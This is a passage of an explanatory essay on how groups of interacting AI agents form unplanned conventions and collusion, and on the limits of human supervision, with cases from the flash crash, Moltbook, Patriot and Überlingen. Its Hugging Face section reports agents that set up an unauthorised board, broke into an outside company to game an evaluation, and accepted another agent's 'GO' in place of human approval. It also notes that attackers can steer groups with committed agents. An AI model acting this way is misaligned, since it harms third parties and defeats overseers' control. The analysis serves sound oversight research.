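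Some letters won more often than chance would suggest. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. They compared the first choices of thousands of single agents, which had no memory yet, with the outcomes of 40 groups per model.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
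| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

(The raw count for Llama 2 contains an apparent misprint; 50.1% follows from the stated sample of 10,000.)

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*, a preference that a group shows even though its members show none when tested alone. The evidence is overwhelming for the Llama models but weak for Claude, whose groups split 26 to 14, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the names of the options. When these were F and J, 24 of 40 Llama 3 groups chose F, a result that chance could easily produce.

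### How a group can prefer what its members do not

The explanation lies in how an agent reacts to its memories. After a match, Llama 3.1 almost always repeated the name that had worked. After a mismatch it usually adopted its partner's name. If both agents do that they simply trade names, and the number of agents using M stays the same. But the model did not treat the two letters alike, as Flint Ashery and colleagues found when they measured its choices after different histories:

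| What the agent remembers | Adopts partner's latest name if it is M | Adopts partner's latest name if it is Q |
|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |

Two agents have each had one match, one on Q and the other on M, and then fail to match with each other. The Q player will choose M next time with a probability of 0.936, and the M player will choose M again with a probability of 0.159. The pair's average number of M choices therefore rises from 1 before the encounter to 1.095 after it. For a pair with two mismatches each, the average rises to about 1.40. Each encounter that adds an M also makes the next agent more likely to match on M, so the group drifts toward M.

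Testing only first choices would have shown no preference. Testing the second choice would have been slightly misleading, because the model leans towards Q after a single mismatch.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

The same study tested how firmly a group holds its convention. The researchers started with groups in which every agent remembered only one name, then introduced a *committed minority* of agents that always play the other name. They looked for the smallest minority that would switch the whole group to that name.

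| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any committed agents, which is why their figure is zero. The highest figure, 16 agents out of 24, is a majority. The 2% figure is a single agent among 48. It comes from three runs with a memory of three encounters, whereas the other models had ten runs and a memory of five. In theoretical models the threshold is between 10% and 40%, and in an experiment with human groups it was about 25%.

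*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers and two others, suggests that there is no general threshold. It measured the threshold for every pairing within several sets of names. In groups built on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from one particular name to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. How easily a convention is overturned can therefore depend on the alternative, and an operator who has tested it against only one knows little about how it would hold up against others.

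### Larger groups, mixed groups and smaller models

Group size can also change which convention emerges. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models from different companies on loaded pairs of words such as "straight" and "gay". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preference, sometimes created one where there was none, and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

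Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size, from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Running 10,000 language models for thousands of encounters would cost too much, so the researchers used a shortcut. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 different memory states. They measured the model's probability of choosing each word in every one of those states, stored the results, and simulated the groups from the stored numbers. For very large groups they could even replace the simulation with an equation:

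dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i will be in state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the sum represents agents entering it. Solving for the points where the shares stop changing shows which conventions a large group can settle on.

Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, but agents from several organisations are unlikely to all run the same model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in mixed groups drawn from seven model families, the stronger model's convention took over. The proposed explanation is that language models tend to repeat whichever name is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. If so, an operator who upgrades a few agents in a well-tested group may change the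 convention of the rest.

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, so an outside check is valuable. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the ten-name game on twelve open models, most of them much smaller. Ten formed conventions. He also tested nine models with committed minorities of up to 40%. The share needed was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three, and no minority succeeded in the other two.

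Some results also depended on how the agents were described, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. One model stopped forming conventions when Bin Tareaf laid out the description of the agent's character as a table instead of a sentence. Another never formed one until he described the agents as self-interested, after which it always did.

### Memorised games and designed rewards

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in these experiments. Scientific papers about coordination games are probably in the models' training text, so the agents may be reproducing published results. They asked 14 models what they recognised in the game's instructions. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that play would converge on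 one option. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the original code makes agents keep the last name that matched, which in their view makes agreement trivial.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that the models recognised a different game from the one they were in. When asked whether they faced one player or a population, the models always answered one player. They advised sticking with the first name that works, which would keep a large group divided because different pairs match on different names. The reply adds that a memorised script doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon one convention for another, or why agents that "know" they should stick to a successful name give it up when a minority keeps playing something else. It also defends the rule in the code as a standard part of the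 naming game that works only within a pair. The later group-size study also supports this defence, because its published model has no such rule and agents choose from a plain record of recent encounters, yet nearly all groups still converged.

This is a good defence of the claim that interaction shaped the outcome. It does not rule out that human text contributed to the agents' willingness to coordinate, and Bin Tareaf's results suggest that it did. In his first version, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth became unreliable. Part of the original agreement had come from copies of one model favouring the same names from the start. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so a shared order could not have helped their agents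 agree.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of a bargaining game in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but in his version the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down anything lower. Only one model in twelve set its minimum at 40, and another accepted offers of 10 points every time. Language models seem to be able to carry over habits that lose them points in a new game, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these findings from a letter game to a real task.

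For control, though, the origin of a habit matters less than whether anyone foresaw its effect. If agents learn a habit of coordinating from human text and their interaction turns it into a group preference for M, the operator still has to deal with a preference that nobody specified and that tests of single agents missed.

The other objection is that the experimenters designed the rewards. They did, so agreement between partners is no surprise. Flint Ashery and colleagues found, however, that agents often treated the partner as an opponent, even though they had rewarded matches and called the game a partnership. The rewards did not determine whether the whole group would agree, or on which name.

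### Hide-and-seek and price-setting

In two older experiments, agents developed unplanned strategies when their interests conflicted or when working together harmed someone else. These agents were programs that learned by trial and error and did not use language.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), researchers at OpenAI had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded hiding and seeking and gave no reward for using objects. As many as six strategies appeared, one after another:

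1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps against the walls and climbed in.
4. The hiders locked the ramps far away before building.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then "surfed" the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box first.

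Surfing exploited a quirk of the simulated physics that let an agent propel itself while standing on a box and take the box along. Like move 37, this was an unforeseen means to a set goal. But the seekers' strategy depended on a difference between the simulator and the real world, which the simulator only approximates. Go has no such gap because its rules are complete. Each new strategy was a response to the previous one, as in the later arms race between Go programs.

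Prices offer a case in which agents that get on too well do the damage. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate, Q(s, p), of the long-run profit from charging price p in situation s, such as after a given set of prices in the previous period. In its standard form, each period updates the estimate:

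new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [profit + δ · best Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The formula has no term for rivals or agreements. Yet the programs consistently learned, without communicating, to charge prices above competitive levels. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high ones.

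As an invented example, suppose each seller earns 10 per period at the high price. A seller that undercuts the others earns 15 once, then 4 in each of three periods of punishment, for a total of 27. Keeping the price high would have earned 40 over the same four periods. High prices therefore persist, like a convention, because each program's best response depends on what the others will do.

Calvano and colleagues found the same behaviour with more sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand. Economists have since disputed how much of it is collusion in the strict sense, because a program that learns poorly can also keep its price high simply because it never discovers that undercutting is profitable. Programs whose learning rule also calculates what untried prices would have earned tend to end up with much lower prices. Regulators can therefore act on the design of the learning rule, which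 they can inspect even when there is no agreement to find.

### What approving each agent separately leaves out

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures in groups of agents by the agents' incentives. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals fail to act together. This would happen if one group had settled on Q and another on M, and the two then had to work together. One of the report's case studies concerns agents that must coordinate while driving. In *conflict*, agents with different goals harm each other or third parties while pursuing those goals. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they should not, as the pricing programs did at their customers' expense.

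The remedies can work against each other. Agents that readily adapt to one another are less likely to miscoordinate, but they may also collude more easily or let a few committed agents lead the group to a bad outcome. Advice to make agents cooperate better is therefore incomplete unless it specifies with whom they should cooperate and for whose benefit.

In all three cases, an inspector could approve every agent and still misjudge the group. A single Llama 3 agent showed no preference between Q and M, but all 40 groups chose M. A pricing program that sets a high price may appear to be just responding to its market. The damage depends on how the other programs respond, which inspecting one program does not cover.

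Testing agents individually could in principle reveal more, since Flint and colleagues predicted how whole groups would behave from one model's responses. But they had to test the model in every memory state it could reach in a group. With two names and five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 states; with ten names and the same memory length, there are about 10 billion. Agents that exchange free text have too many possible states to list in practice. For them, the realistic option is to test the group itself, at the size and with the mix of models it will have in use, and to test it again when either changes.

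An operator can also use committed agents to keep a group on a safe convention or move it away from a bad one. Whether a few agents are enough depends on both the current convention and the alternative. An attacker who can add agents to the group can use the same method.

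## What interacting agents have done outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, interacting programs have disrupted a stock market, filled a social network and broken into a company's computers. These incidents had real stakes, but their causes are harder to establish than those of laboratory results, because researchers did not choose the rules, may lack full records and cannot rerun the events with one condition changed.

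### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and then regained most of the loss. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that some 250 firms had traded the most closely watched futures contract in the hour around the fall. Programs that followed human-written rules carried out much of this trading. Together, they behaved in a way that none of their programmers had specified, and they didn't need to learn anything to do so.

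The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wrote with colleagues from the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the crash to one large order in a nervous market. An investment firm wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall, so it set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The regulators' staff described a loop:

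1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts.
2. These programs hold few contracts at a time, so they soon sold again, largely to one another.
3. The reselling raised the trading volume, although few other buyers had arrived.
4. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

In a hypothetical example, if 20,000 contracts are traded in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no more investors want to buy than before. In one actual 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more.

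At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The large seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest while the market was recovering. This suggests that its orders were dangerous only in combination with other programs' reactions. The timing also suggests that the pause broke the feedback loop, although the price might have turned anyway.

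The pause applied only to futures. Many firms' programs had their own safety limits and stopped trading individual shares when prices moved too fast. Each stop was prudent for the firm, but together the stops removed most of the buyers. Some shares then sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The official account did not settle what caused the Flash Crash. The day after it came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, argued that trading had been growing more one-sided for hours, which drove away the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash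 Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. That pattern could still have made the crash worse.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the official report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, nevertheless thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the official account. Investigators could not agree on how much each participant had contributed, even though they had detailed trading records and the programs followed simple rules rather than using neural networks that nobody can read.

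### Moltbook and its religion

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents. Its agents are language models that run in a framework called OpenClaw, each with a personality file that its owner can write. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives the forum's opening date as 28 January 2026. The article in The Jerusalem Post wrongly places it in 2025, and also claims that the agents developed a religion that nobody had programmed and that this religion helped them coordinate and enforce group norms. Posts about "Crustafarianism", a religion with crustacean symbols, did appear, but it is much less clear who was responsible for them.

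By 2 February, Moltbook was reporting more than 1.5 million sign-ups, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the platform had weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person was running an account. Li reports that the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

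Li then tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Without human prompting, an OpenClaw agent wakes at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. Because a person can prompt it at any moment, Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours would give about 0.2, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours would have the same average but give about 1.4. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

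Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. This classification could be checked against an outage of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall (a figure that must have a different base from the 54.8%). This fits the idea that owners were directly involved in running the irregular accounts.

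The timing of posts is still an indirect measure of human direction. Promotional language and other signs of human direction in the text were not significantly related to timing, which Li takes to mean that these signs capture a different kind of influence. A person could also write a personality file that makes an agent produce religious posts on a regular schedule, and an agent that reacts to events might post irregularly without any human prompting.

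Even so, the evidence strongly suggests that the religion did not arise spontaneously. Li examined six viral phenomena and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's own design and one was mixed. Li includes the founding of religions in the content that came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of human prompting.

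The claim that the religion coordinated the agents has even less support. Unlike the agents in the naming game, those on Moltbook seldom responded to one another. An earlier analysis by Lin and colleagues found that more than 93% of comments received no reply and that about a third of messages duplicated viral templates. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting was social or an "as-if performance", though it allows that agents may socialise in ways unlike human conversation.

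Posting volume alone is weak evidence of whether an account is run by an AI agent or a person. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, roughly one every three and a half minutes. That suggests automation, but the study did not verify that all accounts were non-human. Four accounts in Li's data wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened, after which the share from this kind of bot farming fell to 0.5%. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts drew 96.64% of upvotes, so the posts that made headlines were probably far from typical.

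### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its public models, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

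Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

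The board grew out of tasks that agents could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. One agent left a request for help where others could read it, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the board. They divided up the work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited others that were near the end of their runs and pressed them to risk their own results in experiments for the group.

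Agents also developed conventions. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another, and began their messages with the same two letters, which moved the messages to the top of a list. METR thinks the first agent may have taken the letters from a name it happened to see. The coordination was far from perfect, as agents duplicated work and ignored requests to pause.

The effort was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how the agents had obtained the hidden codes. The agents had found a way to work out the codes without solving the tasks, but their reasoning assumed that the program would check.

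Accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models were seeking test solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's similar conclusion that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already judged their tasks impossible. On either account, OpenAI had set the goal of passing the test, and the attack was an unforeseen means to it.

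The agents' work for the group comes closer to pursuing a goal that nobody set. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. It suspects that this willingness to collaborate carried over from training models to work together. METR adds that the agents also expected the group's research to be broadly useful, so helping may still have served the original goal.

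METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack took off. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Some refused. One hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". It sought approval, as a system with a human in the loop should, but accepted it from another agent rather than a human.

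### Missed warnings and pauses

OpenAI's technical report and its accompanying blog post give this sequence:

- *12 May.* During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- *Late May.* An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
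- *5 July.* OpenAI took down a shared service that the agents had overloaded and compromised. Rebuilding it wiped the board as a side effect, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- *8 July.* Agents set up a new board.
- *19 July.* Another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the next day it linked them to the attack.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model used to sift its security logs helped to flag the attack. The company did not yet know which model was behind the agents. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on their own machines.

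OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack nine days after it started and about ten weeks after the first note. The company estimates in hindsight that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not run such monitors on these tests. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and in June the staff who received one let the run continue.

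OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had reportedly shut down the family of research models by 23 July, though on 29 July it found another version still running. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the attack and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and the run had not started by 26 August. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

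The new controls may not have been enough. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation, which no court has tested, that an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

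### Who noticed and what stopped it

| Case | Who noticed | How fast | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | The futures exchange's automatic system | Within minutes | A five-second pause, at least in futures |
| Moltbook | Outside security researchers and journalists | Within days of the launch | The operator took the site offline and later curbed bot farming |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Within days; OpenAI nine days after the attack began | Many runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |

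METR does not know why so many runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the attack coordinators it had identified. The attack may therefore have stopped partly by luck.

People can stop a group of programs without being able to explain its behaviour, provided they control something the programs depend on. The exchange's system paused futures trading without identifying why prices were falling, and Hugging Face cut off the agents before it knew whose they were. But this only stops activity that depends on the thing being controlled. Shares kept falling after the pause in futures, and after losing access to Hugging Face the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

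### Why the incidents do not give a rate

These cases are known because something went wrong or attracted attention, so they show what interacting programs can do but not how often they do it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, but METR received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from searches for agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. The transcripts are therefore weak evidence about agents that never found the board, or about ordinary use. OpenAI reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests when the company used ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. If this is correct, the July figures would greatly exaggerate the risk in public products, but outsiders have not confirmed it.

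The number of incidents is disputed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. Calculating a rate from either figure would require the number of runs, which OpenAI has.

OpenAI set limits on METR's independent review. It chose the period covered and could redact non-public information, and METR could not query the main model. There was so much material that METR had to delegate much of its analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before the review, METR had called for independent investigations that also trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The review did not cover those causes. California's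 suit and an Australian inquiry into OpenAI may bring out more. After the flash crash, by contrast, regulators could obtain trading records from many firms and did not have to rely on the account of the firm whose program had started selling.

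## Accident reports and experiments on people who supervise automation

The OpenAI staff who let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert in June 2026 were on the loop, but they did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. To control an outcome, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act in time. Even someone with full authority to intervene loses control if they fail at any of these steps.

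### Ten seconds for four steps

Simple arithmetic often shows how long a supervisor has. Suppose two drones are closing on each other at 60 metres a second, and a sensor detects the danger when they are 600 metres apart. Unless one of them moves out of the way, they will collide in 600 / 60 = 10 seconds. Here is an invented way of dividing up that time:

| Step | Seconds | Distance left at the end |
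|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 | 480 m |
| Understand which drones are in danger and where they are heading | 3 | 300 m |
| Decide which one should turn, and which way | 2 | 180 m |
| Act: send the command and wait for the drone to turn | 3 | 0 m |

If the supervisor takes five seconds to understand the situation, the drone has only one second left to receive the command and turn. One person also couldn't handle two such conflicts at once, because each takes seven seconds of attention. Detecting the danger at 1,800 metres would give the supervisor 30 seconds, so a better sensor may improve human control more than a quicker supervisor would. Without a better sensor, somebody has to decide in advance by giving the drones a rule for avoiding each other.

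### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

More time does not help much if the supervisor can't check what the machine reports. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to the think tank CNAS (2017). In the 2003 Iraq War, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft during the war, killing three people.

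One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

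The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and most of them had limited what the crew could understand in that minute:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's equipment for answering queries had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
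- The battery could query aircraft only in an encrypted mode. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

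The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but nearly all their information came from the system they were supposed to check. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". The aviation magazine FlightGlobal called the operators "newly trained", while the British summary says they were fully trained. Both may be accurate, since full training did not prepare them for this situation.

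The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot unit mistook for a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the Army Research Laboratory investigated the human side of both incidents. A general asked for the study because he was worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley's team traced that trust to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not include the warnings. As Patriot gradually became more automated, the crews' job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army kept training them in routines and putting inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited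 standard. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had in a sense done what the Army taught them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, noted that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks, when most alarms are likely to be real. In Iraq, it reported, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, while only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but US units fired on only 11 targets in all, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. A crew looking at an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false, and that share can be high even when the error rate per flight is very low.

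The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over what the system does. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down could already choose not to fire. They had no independent source of information and had not been trained to question what the screen showed.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft near the German town of Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew had followed a human controller when the machine was right, nine months before the Patriot crew trusted a machine that was wrong. All 69 people on the Tupolev and both Boeing pilots died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, examined the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

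Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilots of a possible collision. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

That night the two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. At about the same time, according to the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. One of its crew pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the collision, and less than a minute after the first warning, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster.

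The controller could not supervise well. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, he was working at two screens, his telephones were out of order, and he did not know that warning systems were off line. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the investigators criticised his employer, the Swiss company Skyguide, more widely than anyone else. They also criticised the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, because its rules on how pilots should react to an advisory were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

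Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the Boeing descended. If both had relied on the controller, the Tupolev would have passed below a Boeing that stayed level. The danger arose because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. A rule about which source to obey therefore works like a convention, because its value to each crew depends on what the other crew does.

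The BFU concluded that crews must always follow a resolution advisory without delay and then tell the controller what they are doing. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft, and the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. ICAO now agrees that an advisory takes priority over the controller, according to Code7700.

The problem continued even with a clear rule. In June 2011, an air traffic controller near Bern cleared an aircraft onto a path that converged with another's. According to a summary of the Swiss investigators' findings posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew followed TCAS at first but then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (about 1.1 km) horizontally.

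Under the ICAO rule, pilots should trust the machine and act at once, as the Patriot crews did. The rule is a good one for TCAS because the system has one narrow task and coordinates with the other aircraft, and pilots have too little time for discussion. The Patriot crews received similar advice about software with known classification errors, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. People have to decide before an emergency whether to defer to a machine, based on how well it performs in the conditions they will face.

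### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports have the same bias as the incidents with interacting agents, because they too start from a failure. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. If a crew recognized a false alarm and held fire, there was no accident to investigate.

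The figure of 18% therefore does not measure how often human supervision fails. If Patriot's software had raised 100 false alarms during the war and the crews had rejected 98 of them, supervision would have worked 98% of the time. If it had raised only two and the crews had accepted both, supervision would never have worked. Both cases would have produced the same two shootdowns. To tell which is closer to the truth, we would need to know how many false alarms the crews rejected. An experiment can count such rejections because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong.

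### Automation bias in nine countries

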